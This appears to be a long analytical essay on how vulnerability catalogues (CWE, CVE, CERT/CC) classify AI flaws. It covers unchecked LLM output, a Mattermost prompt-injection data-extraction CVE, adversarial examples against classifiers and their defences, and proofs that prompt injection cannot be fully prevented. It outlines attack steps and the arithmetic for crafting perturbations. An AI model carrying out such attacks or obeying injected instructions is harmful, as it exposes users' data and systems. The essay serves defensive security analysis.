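| CWE-1434 | The product runs the model with settings that cause too many errors | Test the settings and adjust them | Allowed |
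| LLM05:2025 | The product passes model output to other components without cleaning it | The same as for CWE-1426 | Not a CWE entry |

A single attack can involve several of these weaknesses. An attacker might exploit a badly built prompt to make a model write a command, which the product then runs unchecked. The vendor could stop the attack at either step, but checking the output is usually more dependable because a program can compare a command against an exact list, while it cannot reliably detect bad intent in a sentence.

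### Three records under a discouraged entry

GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three CVE records under CWE-1426. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists nineteen under CWE-1427, the newest from August 2026. MITRE's advice and the popularity of prompt injection as a research subject probably explain some of the difference. Neither number measures how common the mistakes are, since a flaw like the one in the help-desk program is usually recorded under CWE-79.

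The best match is CVE-2025-31363, a vulnerability in Mattermost, a workplace messaging program. Its AI plugin has a tool for reading from Jira, a system teams use to track tasks. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-31363* (2025), the plugin did not restrict which internet domains the model could contact through it. A logged-in attacker could use prompt injection to extract data from any server the victim could reach.

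An attacker would probably put instructions somewhere the victim's assistant will read them. The model would then produce a request for the Jira tool with an address the attacker chose, and the plugin would carry out the request with the victim's access. The address is part of the model's output, so the product should have compared it with a list of permitted addresses. The missing check fits CWE-1426 exactly, and a program can enforce this kind of policy without interpreting natural language.

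Mattermost found the flaw itself, scored it 3.0 out of 10 (low) and published it on 16 April 2025. The score is low because the attack is difficult and requires an account and some action by the victim. Versions 9.11.10, 10.4.3, 10.5.1 and 10.6.0 contain the fix. The CVE record does not describe the change, but its wording implies that the plugin now limits the addresses. Retraining the model would have been a poor substitute, because a single successful injection would have defeated it.

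CWE-918, Server-Side Request Forgery, would also be a sensible label for the Mattermost flaw, as an alternative to CWE-1426. It covers servers that fetch an address without making sure it is the intended one, so it describes the same missing check without referring to AI. MITRE uses it for a similar flaw among the examples in CWE-1427, where prompt injection leads to a request forgery. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-31363* (2025) shows that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, added its own label, "NVD-CWE-Other", when it analysed the Mattermost flaw in September 2025. Two organisations therefore classified the same flaw differently, though neither disputed that it was a vulnerability.

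Much less is public about CVE-2025-62453, which affects Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, when used with the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Microsoft published the flaw on 11 November 2025. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) describes it in one sentence, which repeats the name of CWE-1426 and adds that an attacker could bypass a security feature locally. Microsoft does not name the feature. It scored the flaw 5.0 (medium), with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality, and the attack requires some action by the user.

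The feature may have been something like a confirmation prompt before the assistant changes a file, but that is a guess. Microsoft lists version 1.105.0 of the editor as the fix. *CVE-2025-62453*, an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, links the fix to a commit in the editor's source code. The commit may only mark the release, so it is weak evidence about the repair. Even so, Microsoft fixed the problem with a new version of the editor, and customers did not have to wait for a new model.

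Microsoft filed the flaw under both CWE-1426 and CWE-693, Protection Mechanism Failure. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62453* (2025) lists only CWE-693. Omitting CWE-1426 is consistent with its "discouraged" status, but it makes the record less informative, because CWE-693 is a pillar and contains nothing about the model. This suggests that MITRE's advice can do harm when the vendor publishes too little for anyone to find a better root cause.

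The remaining record, CVE-2025-55074, is also from Mattermost and almost certainly has the wrong label. Mattermost's AI plugin failed to enforce access permissions, so users could find out when other people had read a channel. The company's description does not mention model output. A missing permission check belongs under CWE-862, Missing Authorization, and the label seems to have been chosen because the flaw was in an AI plugin. Of the three records, one fits the entry well, one cannot be judged by outsiders, and one appears to be mislabeled. They give some support to MITRE's worry about misinterpretation but are too few to show how common it is.

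### Wrong answers with no attacker

Suppose a museum's chatbot wrongly tells a visitor that the museum is open on Mondays. Nobody has tampered with the chatbot. The visitor wastes a trip, but no data leaks or changes.

Read literally, CWE-1426 might cover a museum chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours. The description includes the product's content policy, and the museum surely intends its chatbot to give the right hours. If the website doesn't check them, it doesn't validate its output against that policy. But the weakness would then be the lack of a check, which is present even when the chatbot is right. The wrong answer is a single output, not a type of mistake that developers make, so it doesn't belong in CWE by itself.

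It isn't a vulnerability either. No attacker is exploiting anything, and accurate opening hours are not a security policy in any ordinary sense. Integrity in security normally means that nobody can alter data without permission, and in the museum's case nobody did. MITRE gives some support to the view that false information also damages integrity, because CWE-1434 lists inaccurate or misleading output as an effect on integrity. But if every false statement counted, every language model would be permanently vulnerable and the CVE list would fill up with reports of factual errors.

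MITRE draws a more useful line in the same entry, where it says errors can amount to a vulnerability if the product uses the results in "security-critical operations or decisions". OWASP similarly distinguishes improper output handling, which concerns what a product passes to other components, from overreliance, which concerns people who, like the museum's visitor, trust the model's accuracy too much.

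Attackers can exploit a model's error without having caused it, as invented software packages show. Programmers usually rely on packages that other people have published. A coding assistant sometimes recommends a package that does not exist, and the same model may invent the same name repeatedly. An attacker who notices can publish a malicious package under that name, and the next programmer who runs the suggested code will install it.

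MITRE's example in CWE-1434 is an assistant that runs at a temperature of 1.5, where the default is 1 and the maximum is 2. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 makes invented package names rarer but does not eliminate them, so MITRE also recommends independently checking that each package exists, is not obsolete and comes from a trusted party. The last check is essential because an attacker's package also exists. When MITRE added the entry in September 2025, it knew of no clear examples of CWE-1434 in the CVE list, and suggested that reports may mainly describe the damage and overlook the settings that caused it.

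Errors with a security effect but no attacker are harder to classify. For example, an AI agent that maintains a company's database might misunderstand an employee's request and delete the customer table. OWASP describes a similar case, in which a user asks a chat feature to delete every table and the application runs the resulting query without checking it. The same check is missing in both cases. If the agent can delete the table by accident, anyone who can influence its input can probably cause the same deletion on purpose, so the vendor should treat the accident as evidence of a vulnerability. If no untrusted person or text can reach the agent, the company has a serious bug to fix, but an attacker can't exploit it.

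## Whether the flaw lies in the learning method itself

A vendor can fix unchecked model output by adding a check, whichever model the product uses. It is less clear what a vendor could fix when slightly altered pictures fool its classifier. If the fault comes from the training method, every classifier trained that way has it, and reporting it product by product achieves little. This argument depends on the flaw being inherent in the learning method, a premise CERT/CC stated in March 2020 in vulnerability note VU#425163, last revised that June.

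### The claim in VU#425163

The note is about gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which normally start at random values. The training program measures the network's error on labelled examples, works out which small adjustments to the parameters would reduce it fastest, makes them, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch of examples for each step.

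CERT/CC claims that an attacker who can influence what such a model classifies can force "arbitrary misclassifications", in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer. Its plain-language summary is that an attacker who can interact with the standard form of the method can always fool it. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, an attack took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time, and better access generally made it easier. CERT/CC calls the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and names no vendors, because the note does not concern a particular product.

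The formal version of the claim uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | An input written as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph |
| y | The label that belongs to x |
| θ | The network's parameters |
| f(θ, x) | The network's answer to x when its parameters are θ |
| L | The loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is |
| E | The average over the inputs and labels that the network is meant to handle |
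| θ* | The parameters with the smallest average loss |
| θ̂ | The "good enough" parameters that training finds in practice |
| x′ and y′ | An altered input, and the different label that the network gives it |
| ε | The distance that the altered input must stay within |

Ideally, training would find θ*, the parameters that minimize E[L(f(θ, x), y)]. For a neural network this often takes too much computation, so people use stochastic gradient descent to find θ̂ instead. CERT/CC claims that for any network trained this way, an attacker can find an x′ that differs from x by less than "some arbitrary ε" but gets an arbitrarily different label. If x is a photograph of a stop sign, x′ is a nearly identical photograph that the network labels however the attacker wants.

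The formula gives a reason to expect errors on altered pictures. E averages the loss over inputs as they normally occur, and a carefully altered picture almost never occurs by accident. A network can therefore have a very small average loss and still be wrong about an altered version of nearly every picture.

### A linear example

A change that nobody notices can have a large effect, as simple arithmetic shows. For example, a very simple classifier might multiply each input by a weight and add up the results to get a score. It answers "stop sign" if the score is above zero and "something else" otherwise. In this example, the classifier has 10,000 inputs, which are the brightness values, from 0 to 1, of the pixels in a 100-by-100 grey picture. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01.

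Suppose an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 steps that computers normally use for brightness. If the attacker brightens pixels that have negative weights and darkens pixels that have positive weights, each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. These changes add up, so the score falls by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. A picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the classifier no longer labels it a stop sign.

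If the direction of each change is random, the effects mostly cancel out. The typical total is 0.0001 times the square root of 10,000, or about 0.01. The picture's score ends up near 0.59 or 0.61, and its label stays the same. The chosen change is a hundred times as effective as a random one of the same size, so a classifier can label grainy photos accurately and still fail against an attacker.

The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, because the chosen effect grows in proportion to that number and the random effect only with its square root. With 100 inputs the chosen effect is ten times the random one, and with a million inputs it is a thousand times as large. Pictures and sound recordings have many inputs, which helps explain why researchers found the problem there.

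Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this linear explanation for neural networks soon after Szegedy's group reported the problem. Real networks are not linear, though researchers have argued that they behave roughly linearly near any given input. The example does not depend on gradient descent, because the arithmetic would be the same if a person had written down the 10,000 weights by hand.

### How small a change

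The phrase "some arbitrary ε" can mean two things. Read literally, it means any distance, however small, which makes the claim false. In the linear example, changing each pixel by less than 0.006 moves the score by less than 0.6, so the picture that scored 0.6 keeps its label.

The same holds for ordinary neural networks because they are continuous, meaning that the output changes as little as one likes if the change in the input is small enough. If the highest-scoring label leads the second by any amount, there is some distance within which no change to the input will alter the label. The only exceptions are inputs exactly on the decision boundary, where two labels tie. Digital pictures are an even simpler case, because a change smaller than one brightness step leaves the picture the same.

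"Arbitrary" could also mean any distance the attacker chooses. The claim would then be true but trivial, because x′ could be an unrelated image and any classifier that uses more than one label would satisfy it.

The claim is interesting only if the distance is fixed and small enough that a person would still give the altered picture its original label. Researchers choose such a distance, attack every picture in a test set within it, and measure the share the model still labels correctly. They call this share robust accuracy, to distinguish it from clean accuracy, the share the model labels correctly without an attack.

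### Whether gradient descent is the cause

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir's *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) gives the best theoretical support for CERT/CC's diagnosis. They studied small networks, with one layer between input and output, and an idealised form of gradient descent that takes infinitely small steps. They first proved that, for the data they considered, there is a network that classifies every training example correctly and is about as robust as possible. Each unit in that network's middle layer responds to a single example, so a small change to the input has little effect on the output.

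They then proved that gradient descent does not find the robust network. For random examples of *d* numbers each, the distance needed to change a label grows like the square root of *d* in the robust network, but only about as fast as the fourth root in the trained network. If *d* becomes 10,000 times larger, the first distance becomes 100 times larger and the second about 10 times. In the trained network, a single small change, either added or subtracted, can alter the label of every training example. This change depends only on the training data, so it fools any network of this type that gradient descent could produce from those data.

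The cause is a bias in gradient descent. Among all the networks that classify the training examples correctly, it ends up with those that do so by a wide margin relative to the size of their parameters. Researchers usually consider this bias a strength because it helps explain why networks do well on new data. But Vardi and colleagues proved that, in this setting, every such network is easy to fool.

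Vardi and colleagues' main theorem requires fewer training examples than there are numbers in each example, which is not how people train large classifiers. They extended it to larger datasets under a further condition, and in their experiments the same small change still flipped almost all the labels when there were many more examples. But the theorem covers only training on unaltered examples, not gradient descent used with a different aim. They also point to earlier proofs that untrained networks with random parameters are often just as fragile, so gradient descent may preserve a fragility that existed before training.

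Other learning methods have the problem too. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) lists support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers among the models that attackers can easily fool. The gradient descent in the title is a way of searching for altered inputs, not a way of training. A nearest-neighbour classifier has almost no training, because it stores the examples and gives a new input the label of the most similar ones. A support vector machine learns by solving an optimisation problem, often by methods other than gradient descent. In one of the paper's examples, a support vector machine for face recognition correctly identifies two men, Adam and Lucas, but mistakes a slightly altered picture of Adam for Lucas.

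CERT/CC limits its note to gradient descent, though it acknowledges attacks on other kinds of machine learning. This keeps the note simple but makes the cause look more specific than it is. Anyone who replaced a neural network with a decision tree because of the note would still have a classifier that attackers can fool.

### What adversarial training achieves

Gradient descent can also produce networks that resist adversarial inputs much better, as adversarial training shows. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to make the loss L(f(θ, x), y) small on average. Adversarial training first looks for the x′ within distance ε of x that gives the highest loss, then adjusts the parameters to make L(f(θ, x′), y) small. The optimiser is still gradient descent, so these networks fall within CERT/CC's formal claim.

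RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks results on standard sets of pictures. The most popular set is CIFAR-10, which contains tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object. In the usual test, an attacker can change each of a photograph's 3,072 numbers by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ordinary network on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%, so CERT/CC's "always" is accurate for a network without defences when changes of this size are allowed. An influential adversarially trained network from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the best network on the leaderboard has 73.71%.

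In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported slightly better results in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, with 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. They replaced the convolutional network that had led this test with a vision transformer, a different design of roughly the same size, and trained it for longer, partly on artificial pictures. An attacker can still make the model misclassify about 21 of every 100 test pictures that it would otherwise get right. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred kinds of object, their robust accuracy was only 44.07%, a little above the 42.66% of the best model on RobustBench.

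ImageNet has larger photographs and a thousand labels, and the usual test permits changes of 4 steps instead of 8. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four strong adversarially trained models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and the best had 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy. Higher accuracy is probably possible. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a model that beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points after training on a much larger collection of pictures. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains in both clean and robust accuracy on all three test sets.

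Making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended ones of the same or similar design. The average loss was 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 7.6 on CIFAR-10 in the 8-step test. That loss may outweigh the benefit for a company whose product is rarely attacked, which is one reason undefended classifiers remain in use.

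Robust accuracy is also an upper limit, because a stronger attack can only lower it. Bunzel gives 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 network, which is its score in the standard test, but RobustBench now lists it at 73.10% after a more thorough attack. Another network fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and an older defence from 18.50% to 7.40%. Some defences only make altered inputs harder to find with the usual search method, and their scores fall sharply under a different one.

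CERT/CC's 2020 advice has held up well against these figures. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and called adversarial training "the only well-tested defense", saying it makes attacks much harder but guarantees nothing. It also recommended testing models against known attacks and surrounding them with other protections, as for any software. It warned that cleaning inputs, or hiding the information attackers use to find adversarial inputs, does not work against an attacker who expects it.

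MITRE's CWE-1039 lists more mitigations, including cleaning or transforming the inputs. It also lists defensive distillation, which Han and Rubinstein had already described in 2017 as proven ineffective. Their paper is the better guide for a developer who has to choose between the two documents.

### Networks that come with a proof

Some networks go further and carry a guarantee, which comes from limiting how steeply the output can change. Suppose a classifier answers yes when its score f(x) is above zero, and the score never changes by more than K times the distance the input moves, where K is called a Lipschitz constant. To change the answer, an attacker must move the score to zero, so no input change shorter than |f(x)| / K can succeed. With more than two labels, the guaranteed distance is the shortest one found by repeating the calculation for each rival label.

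The linear example works this way if distance is the ordinary geometric one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With 10,000 weights of size 0.01, K is 1. Changing all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 is a change of length 1, which shifts the score by at most 1.0, as before. The picture with a score of 0.6 is safe from every change shorter than 0.6.

In a deep network, K is at most the product of the constants of all its layers. That product is usually so large that the guaranteed distance is too small to be useful. Researchers avoid this by building the network from layers that do not stretch distances, so K is at most 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, survey ten years of such designs and note that checking the guarantee for an input takes only one run of the network.

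Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to networks with as many as two billion parameters. They used a modified version of Adam, a popular variant of stochastic gradient descent, that keeps the layers in their special form during training. The lower half of the table gives the networks' certified accuracy, which is the share of pictures that a network labels correctly and for which the guarantee covers the stated distance.

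| Test set | Permitted change | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust or certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | Undefended (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per number | Best of the four that Reznik and colleagues checked | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | Small network from 2020 (RobustBench) | 44.73% | 32.24%, certified |
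| CIFAR-10 | Total length 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7%, certified |
| ImageNet | Total length 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2%, certified |
| ImageNet | Total length 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4%, certified |

An attacker cannot always fool a network trained by gradient descent. For a certified 81.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, no change of total length 36/255 or less can make LipNeXt give a wrong answer. Unlike robust accuracy, this figure cannot fall when attacks improve.

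However, the distances are very small. A length of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each number by about two-thirds of a brightness step, compared with 8 steps in the usual attack. The 81.7% and the 74.97% in the table are therefore not comparable, and the guarantee does not cover the larger change. The small network from 2020 is the only one in the table with a proof at 8 steps. Its certified accuracy of 32.24% almost equals the 32.64% it scores against actual attacks, so its true robustness is known nearly exactly. But it mislabels more than half of the pictures even without an attack, and few companies would want to sell a product built on it.

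### Inputs beyond the small distance

These tests all make small changes to an existing picture, but real attackers are not limited to such changes. CERT/CC's examples include glasses frames that make a face recogniser identify the wearer as someone else, and stickers on a road that made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course. People can see the glasses and the stickers, but do not mistake them for another face or another lane. Robust accuracy at 8/255 does not measure resistance to such attacks.

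Reznik and colleagues tested four robust classifiers on inputs built from scratch. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, tuning each until two of the classifiers confidently gave it different labels, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. On pictures made to split it from another classifier, each classifier matched an individual person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority opinion of the other participants predicted the same choices about 86% of the time.

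The classifiers' agreement with people about 50% of the time is weaker evidence against them than it appears, because the test forced their scores to average about that. Each picture made two classifiers disagree, and each person had to pick one of the two labels, so exactly one classifier agreed with the person every time. The result does show that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

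Adversarial training has thus made classifiers much more stable around ordinary pictures, but it has not made them process images as people do. This is a substantial gap for CWE-1039, which also covers constructed inputs, and leaderboard scores do not show it.

### Whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection

The same question arises for language models in a different form. Researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts and no leaderboard metric as well established as robust accuracy, so the evidence consists mainly of expert judgements and, since 2026, proofs.

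The most cited official statement comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C, wrote that it is very possible nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. A database handles commands and stored data separately, and a parameterised query enforces the separation. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training it to prioritise instructions, or marking which parts of the text are data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

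David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises them to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage they can do. When a model reads an email from a stranger, for example, it should temporarily have no more privileges than the stranger. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

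MITRE's comparison with SQL injection can still be valid, because it concerns the program that receives the model's output, where an exact check is often possible. David C is writing about the model itself, where an exact check is not possible.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later about its web browser Atlas, which has a mode where ChatGPT clicks and types for the user. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams and social engineering (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated system that looks for working attacks so that the company can patch them before criminals use them. The admission is more credible because OpenAI sells the product and would benefit from being able to call it safe.

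Three papers from 2026 contain proofs, each with its own conditions. The broadest proof, in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, applies to models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them, as in current language models. Nobody can reliably recover the source of a piece of text from such a representation. Untrusted text also enters the same computation that decides what the model does, and finite training cannot guarantee the right response to the infinitely many ways of phrasing the same request. Together, these limits rule out perfect prevention. The proof would not cover a model with separate channels for instructions and data, which the paper recommends building.

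The theorem in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) is about what an AI agent can know. Suppose an email tells a company's agent that the manager has approved a supplier's new bank account. If the agent has the same information whether or not the manager approved it, any rule it follows will make it pay in both situations or in neither, so it will be wrong in one of them. Improving the model cannot fix this, and a human clerk with the same information would do no better. The remedy is more information, such as an approval record that outsiders cannot alter. The theorem does not show that every agent faces such a pair of situations.

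*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) examines wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. No wrapper can simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every output safe. Suppose a series of safe prompts comes closer and closer to the limit of what is acceptable. The wrapper leaves them all unchanged, and because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave the prompt exactly at the limit unchanged. It can make only small changes to prompts just beyond the limit, and if prompts become harmful quickly enough there, some remain harmful after rewriting.

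This result does not apply to a wrapper that sharply separates what it accepts from what it rejects, as MITRE's fix for the parrot program does by rejecting everything but a CWE number. It also does not cover changes to the model itself.

The three proofs show that prompt injection will remain possible as long as developers put trusted and untrusted text through the same model in the same form and let the output decide what the product does. They do not show that prompt injection is a permanent feature of AI.

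### The sense in which the flaw is inherent

Ordinary training of a neural network produces a classifier that an attacker can fool on practically every input with a change that people would hardly notice. Other learning methods produce classifiers with the same kind of flaw, so gradient descent is not the only cause. Every defence known so far leaves a substantial share of inputs open to attack or greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. Among networks that are almost equally accurate on unaltered pictures, the share open to attack ranges from about a fifth to all inputs.

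No one can guarantee that a language model will keep instructions and data apart if it receives both in a single stream with nothing to separate them. Almost everyone currently uses this design, but the limitation would not apply to a different one.

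## The argument that an algorithm's flaw is a weakness and not a vendor's vulnerability

CERT/CC called the flaw in VU#425163 a vulnerability but did not give it a CVE ID. In October 2020, seven months after the note came out, three of its four writers and April Galyardt, a colleague at the SEI, published a paper on what would happen if the flaw received one. Spring and colleagues argued that the CVE Program's rules favoured assigning an ID, but reported that many CERT/CC analysts found it easier to regard the flaw as a weakness. They made no final recommendation.

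Some of the analysts' objections were about what the flaw is, and others were about the consequences of assigning it an ID. The second kind is hard to judge without first working out those consequences.

### If gradient descent had a CVE ID

Spring and colleagues imagined that gradient descent had a vulnerability ID and followed it through six stages of vulnerability handling, from discovery to response. Discovery would change least. Researchers had published more than 1,900 papers on adversarial-input attacks since 2014, according to a widely followed list, and those researchers would now count as vulnerability finders.

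Deciding how urgent the flaw is would be harder. Security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 for the reasonable worst case. An attacker might reach a classifier over a network and automate the attack without an account or help from a user. A fooled classifier can change what a whole car does, so the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable part. The same ID would cover the stickers that made a Tesla change lanes, so the worst case includes a crash. The score comes to 10.0, the maximum, even if the attacker learns nothing confidential. In the published note, every CVSS metric is blank and the score is 0.

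Spring and colleagues doubted that a score of 10.0 was reasonable and suspected that the problem lay with CVSS, which also has critics in fields such as medical devices and robotics. They also noted that "reasonable" is hard to define for an algorithm with so many possible uses. The worst case for gradient descent is the worst case across all the products anyone might build with it, so a hospital could not use such a score to decide whether to fix its X-ray classifier or its mail server first.

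Security teams would also struggle to find the affected systems. A scanner can read a web server's version number, but it can't detect how a vendor trained a model, and vendors rarely disclose this. Some might claim their choice of algorithm is a trade secret. Spring and colleagues thought the ID might have no practical effect, because nobody would record it against a deployed system.

The same lack of information would hinder coordination. CERT/CC could not warn the affected vendors without a list of which products use which algorithms, and no such list exists. The researchers who discovered the flaw would wonder why it needed a number after they had known about it for years. Machine-learning researchers also tend to publish their attacks at once, whereas security researchers usually warn a vendor privately and give it time to prepare a fix.

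At the end of the process, a system's owner would know that it was vulnerable but have no patch to install. Spring and colleagues thought this could still be useful, because owners might discover that they had more vulnerable systems than they realised and reconsider whether they needed them or how they protected them. They also hoped that a shared identifier would help machine-learning researchers and security teams, who had no common vocabulary, start talking to each other. They were not worried about the number of new IDs, because a handful of algorithms would add very little to a list that was growing by about 20,000 entries a year.

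### Four reasons to call it a weakness

Several of the four discussed the ID with CERT/CC's analysts and came to think that flaws like VU#425163 might fit better as a category, such as a CWE entry or an item on an OWASP list. Their reasons amount to four premises:

1. Nobody owns gradient descent, so it has no vendor.
2. Systems that use it differ in how much of their input an attacker can control, so the training method alone does not show that anyone can exploit a given system.
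3. The only known remedy is defence in depth, which means surrounding the model with other protections.
4. Many organisations have policies that require them to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly.

This was an informal discussion, not a survey, and Spring and colleagues did not say how many analysts disagreed. They had some sympathy for the conclusion. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues had listed eleven kinds of deliberate attack on machine learning, and Spring and colleagues suggested that each was best understood as a candidate for a CWE entry. CWE-1039 covered one, so at least ten would need new entries.

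But a flaw can be listed as both a weakness and a vulnerability. Spring and colleagues observed that a specific algorithm could be an example of CWE-1039, just as a specific trained model could. So it isn't enough for the analysts to show that the flaw is a type of weakness. They also need to show that gradient descent is not the kind of thing that can have a vulnerability, or that giving the flaw an ID would do no good.

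### An algorithm without an owner

In the CVE system, a vendor usually has the first say on whether a report describes a vulnerability, often assigns the ID, and repairs the product. Nobody can do these jobs for gradient descent. The basic stochastic version for training neural networks dates from the late 1980s, there are many variants, and no standards body maintains any of them. Spring and colleagues considered treating the researchers who wrote the early papers as the vendor, but thought making them responsible for maintenance was a poor fit.

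A company can patent a specific model for a specific purpose but not a general statistical method such as logistic regression. Spring and colleagues argued that something nobody can patent may still have an owner for CVE purposes if a standards body specifies it, but they could not resolve the question to their own satisfaction.

MD5 is an awkward precedent for the analysts because it has a CVE ID, and CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about it in 2008. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, published the MD5 specification as RFC 1321. The IETF could be called MD5's owner in a formal sense, but it never issued a repaired version, and software makers had to move to other algorithms. The CVE Program's current rules also advise CNAs to keep assigning CVE IDs to products that no longer receive fixes.

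The analysts could reply that MD5 is much more definite than gradient descent. Every correct copy of MD5 computes the same fingerprint for the same file, so two files that match in one program match in all of them. Two companies that train classifiers by gradient descent get different networks, and a picture that fools one may not fool the other. MD5 also came with something close to a security promise. Its designer, Ronald Rivest, wrote in the specification that it was conjectured to be infeasible to find two messages with the same fingerprint. Later attacks proved the conjecture wrong. Nobody made a similar promise about gradient descent, which is meant to make the average error small.

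Whether an algorithm has a security policy seems more important than who owns it. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as something that allows someone to violate a security policy, and an algorithm has no policy unless its designers or users give it one. MD5 had one from the start, but a classifier gets one only when somebody builds it into a product and relies on it, for example to open a door.

Considering the product instead of the algorithm also solves most of the ownership problem. CERT/CC's *Vendor* defines a vendor as "the party responsible for updating the product containing the vulnerability", whether that is a multinational or a student with one app. A carmaker is the vendor of the sign reader in its cars, whoever invented the training method.

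*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) points out that ownership may still be unclear at this level. The report came out of a July 2022 workshop that research centres at Georgetown and Stanford held for specialists from industry, academia, law and government. One organisation may own a large general-purpose model, another the version adapted to a particular task, and a third a patent on the training algorithm. The report compares this to the supply-chain problems security teams already have with ordinary software. People can solve the problem of having too many owners by agreeing who does what, but gradient descent has no owner.

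### Systems that attackers cannot reach

A classifier is open to attack only if an attacker can influence what it classifies. The same algorithm may have trained both a classifier that spots broken biscuits on a factory's own conveyor belt and one that reads road signs for a car. Anyone can put stickers on a road sign, but hardly anyone has the means or the motive to attack the biscuit sorter. If the algorithm had a CVE ID, both products would inherit it.

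One objection is that ordinary vulnerabilities vary in the same way. SMB, a protocol for sharing files over a network, has had serious flaws, and the standard advice is to make it available only on a trusted local network. An office that follows this advice still has vulnerable software, but outsiders cannot easily reach it. The CVE record describes the product, and each organisation works out which of its installations are exposed. Spring and colleagues also noted that settings or workarounds can already protect some installations of a vulnerable product.

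However, products that share only a training method may not have the same purpose, whereas installations of one product roughly do. Someone who fools a photo album into labelling a cat as a dog has gained nothing that a security team would care about. Spring and colleagues, following an earlier talk by Householder, used the analogy that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before people invented aeroplanes, and no building had to change to become vulnerable. Similarly, stickers on stop signs became a security problem for machine learning only when there were self-driving cars to misread them. If a vulnerability depends on both a system and its surroundings, it is hard to see how an algorithm could have one regardless of its surroundings.

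This is the best of the analysts' four reasons, because it closely matches MITRE's definition of a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities "under certain circumstances". It is not conclusive, because MD5 has a CVE ID that doesn't exclude the many programs that use it only to check that a download arrived undamaged. But people developed MD5 for security, so security is the obvious context in which to judge it, and gradient descent has no such standard use.

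### A flaw that nobody can close

The other two premises work together. The NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, accepts only flaws with CVE IDs. Federal regulations require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD". Many companies have similar policies. If gradient descent had a CVE ID, every organisation that recorded it against its neural networks would have an overdue item with no patch to close it.

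A flaw can be a vulnerability even if the vendor cannot fix it. If a flaw had to be fixable to count, an unpatched error would become a vulnerability on the day the vendor released the patch. The CVE Program now tells CNAs to assign IDs whether or not a fix exists. Organisations without a patch can still retire the system, reduce the impact with measures such as filters, or accept the risk. If a company's policy allows none of these, the company can change its policy.

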